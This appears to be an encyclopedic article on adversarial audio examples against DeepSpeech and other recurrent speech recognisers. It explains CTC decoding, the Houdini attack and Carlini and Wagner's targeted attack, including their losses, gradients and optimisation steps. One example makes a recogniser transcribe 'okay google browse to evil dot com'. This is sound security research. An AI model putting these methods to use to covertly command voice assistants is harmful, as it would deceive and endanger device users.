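# Adversarial examples against DeepSpeech and other recurrent speech recognisers

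## How a recurrent recogniser turns sound into text, and how attacks on it are measured

An adversarial example for speech is a recording altered slightly so that a person still hears the original words but a speech recogniser outputs different ones. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a viewer to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Since 2017, researchers have published a series of such attacks on recurrent recognisers, which are speech-to-text networks that process audio in short slices called frames and carry an internal state from one frame to the next.

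Much of that work concerns DeepSpeech, a name that covers more than one system. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a network that replaces the hand-built stages of older recognisers and learns to turn sound directly into letters, which the field calls "end-to-end" recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a deeper successor for English and Mandarin. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, then wrote an open-source engine modelled on both papers. Its launch announcement, *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017), reports a word error rate of 6.5% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English.

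Mozilla released trained models as well as code, so anyone could run the network on their own computer and compute how its output would respond to a change in any part of the audio. This made it a convenient target. In attack papers, "DeepSpeech" usually means Mozilla's version.

### From samples to frames

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack on DeepSpeech that became a reference point for later attacks. The paper represents a one-second recording as a vector x of 16,000 samples, each a signed 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of the same length and submits x + δ to the recogniser.

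DeepSpeech converts each short stretch of sound into 26 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), before passing it to the network. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe the usual steps in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*. The software boosts the high frequencies, whose energy fades faster, and cuts the signal into frames. It multiplies each frame by a window function, which limits the leakage of energy from one frequency to another, and a Fourier transform then turns the frame into a spectrum. A bank of filters on the mel scale, which follows how people perceive pitch, adds up the energy in each band, and a last transform condenses these band energies into the MFCCs. The MFCCs keep the broad shape of the spectrum but lose most of its fine detail.

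None of this protects the network from an attacker who knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients back through the whole feature calculation to the raw audio samples, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

The default settings in Mozilla's *Command-line flags for the training scripts* use a 32-millisecond window every 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 frames a second. Early versions reached the same rate by computing features every 10 milliseconds over 25-millisecond windows and discarding every second set, according to a user and a developer in *MFCC feature dimensions*, a thread on Mozilla's forum. According to the same thread, the network takes 494 numbers as input at each step, made up of 26 coefficients from each of 19 frames (the current frame and nine on either side). A single altered sample falls inside one or two windows, so it affects the input at 19 or 20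 successive steps even before the recurrent layer processes it.

Three feed-forward layers come next, each 2,048 units wide by default. Each unit passes its weighted input z through min(max(0, z), 20), which sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at 20. The fourth layer is recurrent. Carlini and Wagner describe a recurrent network as a function (s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), which takes the current state and frame and returns a new state and an output. After one more feed-forward layer, the output layer gives a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". It produces 50 of these probability distributions per second of sound.

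### What the attack papers get wrong about the architecture

Carlini and Wagner cite Baidu's 2014 paper for DeepSpeech, but the system they describe, with MFCC input and LSTM units, matches Mozilla's engine rather than Baidu's. An LSTM (long short-term memory) unit is a recurrent unit with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. In the Baidu paper, Hannun and colleagues used spectrograms as input and deliberately left out LSTMs. The recurrent layer is the hardest part to speed up because it has to run one step after another, and the extra gate computations would have slowed it down further.

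Mozilla's own pages are also inconsistent about the recurrent layer. The equations in Mozilla's *DeepSpeech Model* show a plain recurrence without gates, but according to the same page, the engine "differs in many respects" from the one it was modelled on. The code in Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018) uses an LSTM.

That post also records a change that matters more to an attacker. Before version 0.2, the recurrent layer ran over the recording in both directions, so the software needed the whole file before it could produce a letter. Since version 0.2, in autumn 2018, the layer has run forward only, and the engine can transcribe live speech in chunks of 16 steps, or 320 milliseconds. A perturbation at the end of a recording can change the first letter of the transcript in the two-way network, but in the forward-only network later sound can affect a frame only through the nine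 frames of look-ahead, about 180 milliseconds. Carlini and Wagner published before the change, so they attacked the two-way version. When a paper reports results on "DeepSpeech" without a version number, the reader has to guess the version from the paper's date.

DeepSpeech 2 has a different and much larger design. Amodei and colleagues applied one to three convolutional layers to the spectrogram, followed by one to seven recurrent layers, either plain or built from gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM). They used batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network during training, and trained the English system on 11,940 hours of speech.

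| System | Input features | Layers before the recurrence | Recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, DeepSpeech (2014) | Spectrogram | 3 feed-forward | 1 two-way layer, plain units |
| Baidu, DeepSpeech 2 (2015) | Spectrogram | 1 to 3 convolutional | 1 to 7 layers, plain or GRU; two-way in most experiments, forward-only in deployment |
| Mozilla, before 0.2 | MFCC | 3 feed-forward | 1 two-way LSTM layer |
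| Mozilla, from 0.2 | MFCC | 3 feed-forward | 1 forward LSTM layer |

### From frames to a phrase

The recogniser still has to turn its fifty distributions a second into a sentence. The training data has no labels showing which frame belongs to which letter, and people hold vowels for different lengths of time. All the systems in the table handle this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

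CTC starts from an alignment, a sequence with exactly one symbol for each frame. It reduces the alignment to text by merging adjacent identical symbols and then deleting the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, where ε is the blank, a a b ε ε b becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's keep them from merging.

At 50 frames a second, the transcript can hold at most 50 characters per second of audio, and slightly fewer if the text has double letters. Real speech uses far fewer; Amodei and colleagues counted an average of 14.1 characters a second in their English training data. The transcript of a short clip can therefore be much longer than anything a person could say in that time, and at ordinary speaking rates a very large number of alignments reduce to the same phrase.

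The network gives each alignment π a probability, the product of the probabilities of its symbols frame by frame. The probability of a phrase p is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it, and the CTC loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum:

Pr(p | x) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i), where π runs over the alignments of p and i over the frames

CTC-loss(x, p) = −log Pr(p | x)

Dynamic programming computes the sum quickly, even though the number of alignments grows exponentially with length. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss for the correct transcript. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed, replace p with a phrase of their choice, and adjust the audio to lower the same loss. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation starts from this approach.

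This can go wrong even in a two-frame recording. Suppose that in each frame the blank has probability 0.6, the letter "a" has 0.4, and every other symbol has zero. Four alignments then have nonzero probability.

| Alignment | Probability | Reduces to |
|---|---|---|
| ε ε | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | nothing |
| a ε | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | "a" |
| ε a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | "a" |
| a a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | "a" |

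The most likely single alignment is the pair of blanks. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and then reduces the result, so it returns an empty transcript. But the phrase "a" has a total probability of 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64 and a loss of −log 0.64, about 0.45, while the empty phrase has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. Beam-search decoding returns "a" because it keeps many candidate phrases as it moves through the frames and adds up the probabilities of the alignments behind each one.

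An attacker who wanted "a" and tested only with beam search would count this recording as a success, but it would fail on a greedy decoder. An attacker who wanted silence and tested only with the greedy decoder would likewise miss the failure under beam search. Any phrase with a loss under log 2, about 0.69, has more than half of the total probability, so an exact search over phrases must return it, but greedy decoding can still miss it, as it does here.

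A loss that low guarantees that an exact search will return the target phrase, but a much higher loss can also be enough. For a whole sentence, the probability is spread over so many near-identical spellings that even the most likely one may have only a small share. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the recogniser produced the target phrase once the loss was below 10, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 22,000.

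The mismatch between decoders affects real attacks. Carlini and Wagner's first method, which uses the CTC loss, gave perturbations with a mean relative loudness of −31 dB (explained below). A refined version lowered the mean to −38 dB, but they could guarantee those quieter examples only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original without matching the target.

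A language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is as English, complicates matters further. Hannun and colleagues searched for the text c with the highest value of

Q(c) = log P(c | x) + α log P_lm(c) + β × (number of words in c)

where P_lm is the language model's probability and α and β are weights that they tuned on held-out data. The gain for ordinary users is large. Their network on its own wrote "arther n tickets for the game", and the language model turned this into "are there any tickets for the game". For a targeted attack the same correction works as resistance whenever the chosen phrase is odd English. Mozilla's default for α is about 0.93. At that weight, a target that the language model rates a hundred times less probable than a rival of the same word count must be about 73 times more probable than the rival on the sound alone, just to draw level.

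Mozilla's engine does not always use an external language model, which *CTC beam search decoder* lists as optional. The beam holds 1,024 candidates by default in Mozilla's training scripts, 512 in the 2018 sample program, and typically 1,000 to 8,000 at Baidu. An attack's success rate applies only to the combination of weights, decoder and language model it was measured on, so a careful paper names all three.

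### Recognisers without CTC, and the end of DeepSpeech

The attack literature also covers two other families of recogniser. Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS) has an encoder that processes the whole recording and a decoder that then writes the text one symbol at a time. At each step, the decoder uses a weighting called attention to focus on the stretches of sound that matter for the next symbol. LAS has no blank and no output per frame. The recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T) keeps the blank and moves through the audio frame by frame, but it also takes in the text it has already produced and can emit several symbols in one frame. To attack either model, an attacker has to replace the CTC loss with that model's own loss. A technique that depends on which frame holds which letter has no direct equivalent in LAS.

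Mozilla no longer maintains DeepSpeech. In 2021 it announced in *DeepSpeech update, grant and playbook* that it was preparing to end staff maintenance of the code. By 7 July, Thiele (2021), in *Getting error while working with API*, had told a user on Mozilla's forum that the project was no longer maintained. The repository page, *Project DeepSpeech*, now carries the notice "This project is now discontinued", and Mozilla made it a read-only archive on 19 June 2025. Most of the original developers had moved to a successor project, Coqui, but Coqui has also stopped actively maintaining its speech-to-text engine and points to a shift towards newer models such as OpenAI's Whisper.

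DeepSpeech no longer changes, so researchers can still repeat old experiments on the published models, but no official update will fix the vulnerabilities they find. A high success rate against it in a recent paper is, by itself, little evidence of how vulnerable the recognisers people now use are.

### What the attacker wants and what he can see

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack must produce a transcript that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are much more useful to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recogniser that hears "test sentence" and writes "test sentense", an error that gains the attacker almost nothing. They counted a targeted attack as successful only when the output matched the target exactly. Other authors use looser criteria, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

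Attacks also vary in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each of the 16,000 samples a second to make the target more likely. Researchers call every other attack "black-box", a term they use loosely. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, apply it to an attacker with no information about the system, while Zhan and colleagues apply it to one who can submit audio and receive either the transcript or the confidence of the top few results.

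The term "black-box" is too broad on its own because it covers attackers who receive very different information. A score-based black-box attacker cannot see the weights but receives numbers, such as character probabilities or a loss, and can use them to tell whether a small change helped even when the text stays the same. A transcript-only attacker receives only the final text. Most small changes leave that text unchanged, so the attacker learns very little from most attempts. In both cases, the natural measure of effort is the number of queries, where a query is one submission of an audio file to the recogniser.

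Perturbed recordings also differ from some better-known attacks on voice assistants. Hidden voice commands are synthesised sounds that people hear as noise but the recogniser transcribes as words. They are not made from an existing recording whose content a listener should still hear. Ultrasonic commands are too high-pitched for people to hear and exploit the microphone circuitry. Liu and colleagues place ultrasonic commands at the stage where a device converts sound into a digital signal, whereas adversarial examples act on the neural network at a later stage.

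### Measuring the damage and the noise

Researchers mostly measure an attack's effect on the transcript by the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words one must substitute, delete or insert to turn one transcript into another, divided by the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) does the same with characters. Transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense" gives a WER of 50% but a CER of about 8% (one wrong character in 13), so the same attack can look severe or minor depending on the metric. Insertions can push either rate above 100%.

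The meaning of a word error rate (WER) also depends on the reference transcript. In an untargeted attack the reference is what the speaker said, so the attacker wants a high rate. In a targeted attack it is usually the attacker's chosen phrase, so the attacker wants a rate of zero. Zhan and colleagues describe the practice of counting an attack as successful once the WER passes some threshold, which makes the success rate depend on the threshold chosen. Recognisers also make mistakes on unaltered speech, so an untargeted result needs to be reported alongside the error rate on that speech.

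How loud the perturbation is turns out to be harder to pin down. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks. Their measure, the relative loudness, is

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ_i|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x_i|)

and it is negative whenever the perturbation peaks lower than the recording. If the recording peaks at 10,000, a perturbation that peaks at 282 is at −31 dB and one that peaks at 126 is at −38 dB. Carlini and Wagner liken 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

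Many other papers use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares average power over the whole clip:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_x / P_δ)

where P is the mean of the squared samples. Higher is quieter here, so the sign runs the other way, but flipping the sign does not convert one measure into the other. Say that the recording with a peak of 10,000 has a root-mean-square level of 1,000, and take two perturbations that both peak at 282. The first sits at plus or minus 282 in every sample, and the SNR is 11 dB. The second reaches 282 in one sample out of a hundred and is zero elsewhere, and the SNR is 31 dB. Both are at −31 dB by Carlini and Wagner's measure, though the first carries a hundred times the power of the second.

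Specialists do confuse relative loudness with SNR. Zhan and colleagues' survey reports that Carlini and Wagner's examples had an SNR of 15 to 45 dB, but Carlini and Wagner gave a 95% interval of −15 to −45 dB for relative loudness and no SNR. Comparing the survey's figure with another attack's SNR would mean comparing a peak with an average.

Neither number measures what a person hears. The same noise can be inaudible during a loud vowel but obvious in the pause after it, so some later attacks use masking thresholds, the levels below which other sounds make a noise inaudible.

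Some papers give a similarity instead, as a percentage or a correlation. Carlini and Wagner's abstract promises audio "over 99.9% similar" to the original and does not define the percentage. It may come from the relative loudness: at −31 dB the squared ratio of the peaks is 0.08%, which leaves 99.92%. A correlation of 0.999 between the original and the altered recording would be a different claim, and one can work out what it implies. The conversion is elementary arithmetic done for the sake of comparison, not a figure from the attack papers, and it assumes that the perturbation is uncorrelated with the recording and that both average to zero. The correlation r between x and x + δ is then 1/√(1 + P_δ/P_x), so

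P_δ / P_x = 1/r² − 1

At a correlation of r = 0.999, the noise has 0.2% of the signal's power, an SNR of about 27 dB. At r = 0.946, it has 11.7%, an SNR of about 9 dB. This small drop in correlation corresponds to nearly sixty times as much noise power.

The assumption can fail because an attacker can use noise that is related to the speech. For instance, a perturbation that partly cancels a word is negatively correlated with the recording. In the extreme case, δ is an exact copy of x, so the altered recording is the original at twice the amplitude, with a correlation of exactly 1 and an SNR of 0 dB.

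## Houdini: degrading DeepSpeech-2 with gradients in 2017

An attacker who wants to spoil a transcript wants a high word error rate, but the word error rate has no usable gradient. A slight change to the input almost always leaves the decoded text unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and the rate jumps at the rare points where a word changes. In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Adi and two colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Bar-Ilan University proposed a substitute that does have a gradient. They tried it on two vision tasks and on a speech recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2.

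The obvious substitute for the word error rate is the CTC loss, since the recogniser's makers already used it for training. Raising this loss makes the correct transcript less probable, but the word error rate does not change if that transcript is still more probable than any other. Cisse and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that the loss and the error rate rise together, so an attacker can at best hope for a strong correlation.

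The Houdini paper also considers an older substitute for the word error rate, the structured probit loss. This loss averages the word error rate over many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights, which smooths out the jumps. Getting a stable gradient requires running the network hundreds to thousands of times at every step.

### The loss and its gradient

Let y be the correct transcript, ŷ a rival transcript, and g(x, y) the score that the network gives to y for the input x. The Houdini loss is

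ℓ_H = Pr[ g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ] × ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The difference between the scores is the margin. The factor ℓ(ŷ, y) is the "task loss", the measure that the attacker really cares about, which for speech is the word error rate of ŷ against y.

Suppose the rival transcript ŷ outscores the correct one by 1, so the margin is −1, and ŷ has a word error rate of 0.4. A standard normal draw exceeds −1 with probability 0.84, so the Houdini loss is 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.34. At a margin of −3, the loss is just under 0.40. The Houdini loss is a lower bound on the task loss, here the word error rate of ŷ, because a probability cannot exceed 1. It approaches the task loss as ŷ's lead over the correct transcript grows.

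Unlike the word error rate, the probability changes smoothly with the scores. Writing m for the margin, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ℓ_H = (1/√(2π)) × e^(−m²/2) × ℓ(ŷ, y) × [ ∇g(x, ŷ) − ∇g(x, y) ]

A step along this gradient raises the rival's score and lowers that of the correct transcript.

Cisse and colleagues computed the scores with the forward-backward algorithm, the dynamic programming method at the core of CTC. A forward pass sums the probabilities of all the ways to reach each symbol of a phrase by a given frame, and a backward pass sums the probabilities of all the ways to finish the phrase from there. Together they give the total probability of the alignments that pass through that symbol at that frame. Dividing this total by the network's probability for the symbol gives the derivative of the phrase's probability with respect to that output.

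In the earlier two-frame recording, the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4 in each frame. The alignments of the phrase "a" that put the letter in the first frame have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, and dividing by 0.4 gives a derivative of 1. For a blank in the first frame, the derivative is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4. Backpropagation carries these derivatives from the network's outputs back to its input.

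The formula also shows that the word error rate has less influence than the idea suggests. For a given recording and rival, ℓ(ŷ, y) is a positive number that multiplies the whole gradient, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that Cisse and colleagues describe as one way to use their loss, does not use this length. It adds a fixed amount ε to every input value where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. With this method, the word error rate can affect the perturbation only through the choice of ŷ.

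### The experiment on LibriSpeech

The recogniser had two convolutional layers, seven bidirectional LSTM layers and one fully connected layer. It resembled DeepSpeech 2 but was not Baidu's system, which used plain recurrent or GRU units, and it was unrelated to Mozilla's engine. Its input was a spectrogram computed over 25-millisecond windows. Without a language model, it had a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5% on unaltered LibriSpeech recordings.

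Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 clips of the clean LibriSpeech test set with the CTC loss and, separately, with Houdini. They tested each loss at four values of ε, the most that any single input value may change.

| ε | CTC attack, WER | Houdini, WER | CTC attack, CER | Houdini, CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
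| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Houdini caused more errors than the CTC attack at every distortion level. Its relative lead was largest at the smallest distortion, an ε of 0.05, where its word error rate was 2.3 times as high. The gap is wider after subtracting the 12% error rate that the recogniser has without an attack, because the CTC attack added 8 percentage points and Houdini added 34.5. The CTC attack needed an ε of 0.2 to cause slightly more errors than Houdini did at 0.05.

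The reason Houdini outperformed the CTC loss is less clear. When the recogniser transcribes a clip correctly, ŷ equals y, the task loss is zero and the gradient vanishes, so the attacker has to supply a decoy transcript. Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" for every clip. That phrase has a word error rate of 100% against almost any sentence, so ℓ(ŷ, y) was practically constant. The advantage must have come from using two transcripts at once, pushing the recogniser away from the correct one and towards the decoy, whereas a CTC loss uses only one.

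The decoy also weakens the claim to a lower bound, because the bound applies to the word error rate of "Forty Two", which the recogniser almost never outputs, rather than to that of the garbled text it does output. Cisse and colleagues expected the margin m to be small, which would keep the factor e^(−m²/2) near 1. They do not state whether their scores are probabilities or their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a correct sentence would probably outscore an unrelated phrase by much more than 10, and a margin of 10 already makes the factor about 2 × 10⁻²². The sign method still works with a factor this small, provided the software does not round it to zero.

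The character error rates deserve some suspicion. A hundred words of English take up roughly 550 characters with spaces, so a character error rate of 6.5% means about 36 wrong characters. A wrong letter spoils one word, and a missing or extra space can spoil two. Thirty-six wrong characters can therefore cause at most 72 word errors, and nearly all of them would have to involve spaces to reach the 66.5 in the table. But the one attacked transcript that Cisse and colleagues print beside its spectrogram, "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir" for "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", has mostly wrong letters and a character error rate of about 38%. The word error rates are safer to rely on, though the mismatch could come from either column.

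### What listeners heard, and how the sound was rebuilt

To test whether people could hear the perturbation, Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test with 100 attacked clips and about 100 listeners. Each listener heard the original and attacked versions of a clip, then heard one of them again and had to say which it was. At least nine people judged each clip. Listeners chose correctly 53.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

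Cisse and colleagues concluded that the difference was not statistically significant, but they report no test. Nine judgements on each of 100 clips make at least 900 answers, and with 900 answers, 53.73% is about 2.2 standard errors above 50%. That would be significant at the usual 5% level if the answers were independent, but answers from the same listener may not be. Even so, an advantage of about four percentage points over guessing is small.

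The listening result covers only the smallest distortion. Cisse and colleagues report the same 53.73% for Houdini when they compare it with the probit loss at ε = 0.05. The probit attack, which averaged over 20 noisy copies of the network, reached a slightly higher character error rate (5.97% against 4.50%), but listeners recognised its examples every time because it seemed to add white noise. The paper gives no listening result for ε = 0.3, where the word error rate was 96.1%.

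The network took spectrograms as input, but listeners need a sound file. According to Gong and Poellabauer's *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017), Houdini perturbed the magnitude spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency but not its phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. This fits the description of the model, since a gradient attack would naturally perturb the model's input. ε therefore measures a change in the spectrogram. Cisse and colleagues do not give the spectrogram's scale, so ε cannot be converted into a relative loudness or an SNR to compare Houdini with later attacks on the waveform.

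Turning an altered magnitude spectrogram back into sound is difficult. The attacker has to supply the missing phase, and because the windows overlap, neighbouring frames share samples and must agree with one another. A spectrogram altered value by value may match no real sound, in which case the rebuilt audio has a different spectrogram from the one the attacker optimised. Cisse and colleagues do not say how they rebuilt the audio, or whether they computed the error rates in the table from the altered spectrograms or from the finished sound files.

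A reviewer for the 2017 machine-learning conference NIPS heard buzzing in the sound files submitted with the paper and attributed it to poor reconstruction. The listening test could still have come out near 50% if the "original" clips had gone through the same reconstruction and also buzzed.

Two other projects from 2017 show how much this step matters. Dan Iter, Jade Huang and Mike Jermann perturbed the MFCCs of a recording and rebuilt speech from them. Gong and Poellabauer described the result as recognisable but very different from the original. They also rebuilt clips from MFCCs without any attack and played them to ten people, who judged only 6% natural.

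Gong and Poellabauer perturbed the raw waveform, which avoided the need for reconstruction, but they attacked networks that classify a speaker's emotion, gender or identity rather than speech recognisers. In their recurrent classifier, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of the 96,000 samples in a clip, even with LSTM units. They therefore computed the perturbation on a convolutional network and applied it to the recurrent one. This raised the recurrent network's error rate at telling sad from angry speech from 16% to 48%, close to chance. That network gives a single output after the last frame, so early sound can affect the loss only through all the recurrent steps that follow it. A CTC recogniser gives an output for every frame, so early sound can affect the loss through far fewer steps.

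### The Google Voice demonstration

Cisse and colleagues also played clips aloud to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose weights they did not have. They had made the adversarial clips using their own recogniser, so any effect on Google's would be transfer. They print transcripts for two sentences.

Based on a word-by-word count of the printed transcripts, the application's word error rates for the two sentences were 12% and 20% on the original recordings, and 65% and 80% on the attacked ones. For example, the application transcribed the attacked recording of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

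These are large differences, but Cisse and colleagues do not report how many clips they played or how often the application failed. They also do not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength. If the original clips did not go through the spectrogram reconstruction, artefacts from that step alone could account for some of the errors. Researchers did not systematically study how well attacks transfer between recognisers until later.

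### Where the attack stopped

The attacks described so far were untargeted. For a targeted attack, Cisse and colleagues set ŷ to a phrase of their choice and repeated the step many times, each time starting from the previous result. Neither of the two examples they print fully reached its target, although the targets already sounded somewhat like the original.

| Target | Spoken | Output after the attack |
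|---|---|---|
| "a green thank saint frenzier" | "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" | "a green thanked saint fredstus savia" |
| "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" | "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness" | "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser" |

The output in the top row has a word error rate of 60% against the target. The rate in the bottom row is 125%, because the output contains more words than the target and only two of them match. When the target sounded very different from the original, the recogniser made mistakes, but its output did not reliably get closer to the target phrase.

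The same loss had worked for targeted attacks on images. Cisse and colleagues made one network report a standing person as lying down, and another mark out the shape of a cartoon minion in a picture that contained none. They concluded that targeted attacks on speech recognisers "seem to be much more challenging" than attacks on these vision systems. Within months, Carlini and Wagner made Mozilla's DeepSpeech output any exact phrase they chose, which suggests that the difficulty came more from the method than from speech itself.

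## The Carlini and Wagner attack: making DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase

The web page for Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper has two recordings that sound almost the same. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". Houdini, an earlier attack, had missed its target phrases even when they sounded like the original, but Carlini and Wagner's attack exactly matched every target they tried. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it as the first successful targeted attack on audio.

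Most of the method came from attacks on images. In slides for a 2018 talk, Carlini and Wagner present the CTC loss as the only change needed to apply it to speech, but a few smaller details also mattered.

### Replacing the decoding constraint with a loss

Let x be the recording, t the target phrase and C(x) the text that the decoder returns for x. The attacker wants the quietest perturbation δ that gives the target:

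minimise dB_x(δ)
such that C(x + δ) = t, and every sample of x + δ lies between −M and M

Here M is 2¹⁵, the limit of a 16-bit sample. This limit is easy to enforce because the software can clip any value beyond it.

The decoding constraint, C(x + δ) = t, is much harder. It either holds or fails, so, like the word error rate, it gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

The usual remedy is to drop the constraint and add a penalty for missing the target:

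minimise dB_x(δ) + c × ℓ(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how much weight reaching the target phrase has relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. Ideally, the loss ℓ is zero or less exactly when the decoder returns t. Such a loss is easy to write for an image classifier, which assigns a probability to each possible label. It is harder to write for a speech recogniser, because the network assigns probabilities to symbols in each frame and a decoder must then turn these into a phrase.

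Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss, which meets half of the requirement. When the loss is zero, the decoder must return the target, because the target has a total probability of 1. But the decoder also returns the target at many losses above zero. An attack that keeps lowering the loss after the decoder first returns the target still produces a working example, but with a louder perturbation than necessary.

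The loudness term also causes trouble, because dB_x(δ) depends only on the largest sample of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner had met this problem with images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Suppose one value of δ is 0.5 and another is just below 0.5. The penalty lowers only the first, so the next step may raise the second above it. The penalty then applies to the second value instead, and the search can alternate between the two without making progress.

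The speech attack therefore penalises the sum of the squares of all the samples, written |δ|², and handles the peak with a separate cap τ:

minimise |δ|² + c × CTC-loss(x + δ, t)
such that dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

In sample units, the cap means that no |δ_i| may exceed max |x_i| × 10^(τ/20). (The preprint leaves out the factor max |x_i|.)

The attacker starts with a high cap on the perturbation's loudness and runs gradient descent until the recogniser outputs the target phrase. He then lowers the cap and continues. When he can no longer find a solution, he keeps the successful example with the quietest perturbation.

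The code that Carlini and Wagner released checks the transcript every ten iterations and multiplies the cap by 0.8 after each success, a cut of about 1.9 dB. If the perturbation already peaks below the cap, the code first lowers the cap to that peak. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, nine cuts would lower a cap of 2,000 (−14 dB) to 268 (just under −31 dB). These settings may differ from those used for the published results because, according to its README, the current code is not the code used in the paper.

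### From the loss back to the raw samples

To lower the CTC loss, the attacker needs its derivative with respect to every sample of the recording. The calculation begins at the network's output, with the logits, the raw scores that the last step turns into probabilities. By a standard property of CTC, the derivative for a given symbol in a given frame is

(the network's probability for that symbol) − (the share of the target's probability that comes from alignments with that symbol in that frame)

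In the earlier two-frame recording, the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4 in each frame. The phrase "a" has a total probability of 0.64, of which 0.40 comes from alignments with the letter in the first frame. Those alignments make up 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625 of the total, so the derivative for "a" in the first frame is 0.4 − 0.625 = −0.225. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the score of "a" in that frame and lowers the score of the blank.

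Backpropagation carries these derivatives through the recurrent layer and the feed-forward layers to the MFCCs. To carry them further, to the audio samples, the attacker needs a differentiable version of the feature extraction. Carlini and Wagner's released code rebuilds the MFCC calculation in TensorFlow, the library that runs the network. It follows the usual steps and then replaces the first coefficient with the logarithm of the frame's total energy.

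Every step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each audio sample. The reconstructed feature extraction has to match DeepSpeech's own, so the code depends on particular versions of DeepSpeech. According to the Carlini and Wagner README, the released code targets version 0.4.1, and attacking version 0.5.1 would require rewriting much of it because Mozilla changed the feature extraction.

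The attack adjusts the whole recording at every iteration. Earlier work on hidden voice commands built its sounds one frame after another because it targeted an older kind of recogniser based on a hidden Markov model. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 10 and at most 5,000 iterations.

Gradient descent produces fractional sample values, but a 16-bit recording stores whole numbers, and rounding can stop an adversarial example from working. Carlini and Wagner therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input during the optimisation. Rounding moves a sample by at most half a unit, so an example that works despite this noise will usually still work after rounding.

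### A second stage for greedy decoders

Minimising the CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation on letters that are already correct. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the audio for "A" is made to sound more like an "A" to the recogniser. In the two-frame recording, an exact search already returns "a", which has 64% of the probability, yet the derivative of −0.225 would still push the audio further towards "a".

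For the second stage, Carlini and Wagner adapted a loss from their work on images that stops at the point where a symbol wins. If y holds the network's outputs for one frame and s is the symbol wanted there, the margin loss is

ℓ(y, s) = max( max_{s′≠s} y_{s′} − y_s, 0 )

The loss for each frame measures how far the wanted symbol's score falls below the highest score of any other symbol. Once the wanted symbol scores highest, the loss is zero and that frame no longer affects how the audio is changed.

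Both the preprint and the workshop version of the paper print the subtraction in reverse, as y_s − max y_{s′}. That loss is zero while the wanted symbol scores below the highest-scoring alternative and positive once it scores above it, so minimising the loss would drive the recogniser away from the target. The surrounding text describes the correct behaviour, and the 2016 paper on images prints the terms in the correct order, so the reversed formula is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up.

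The paper is also unclear about whether y holds probabilities or logits. Its notation defines the network's output as probabilities, but the workshop version calls the loss "logit-based". The choice made a large difference in attacks on images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a margin loss on probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of average-case attacks on handwritten digits, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. The same loss on logits always succeeded.

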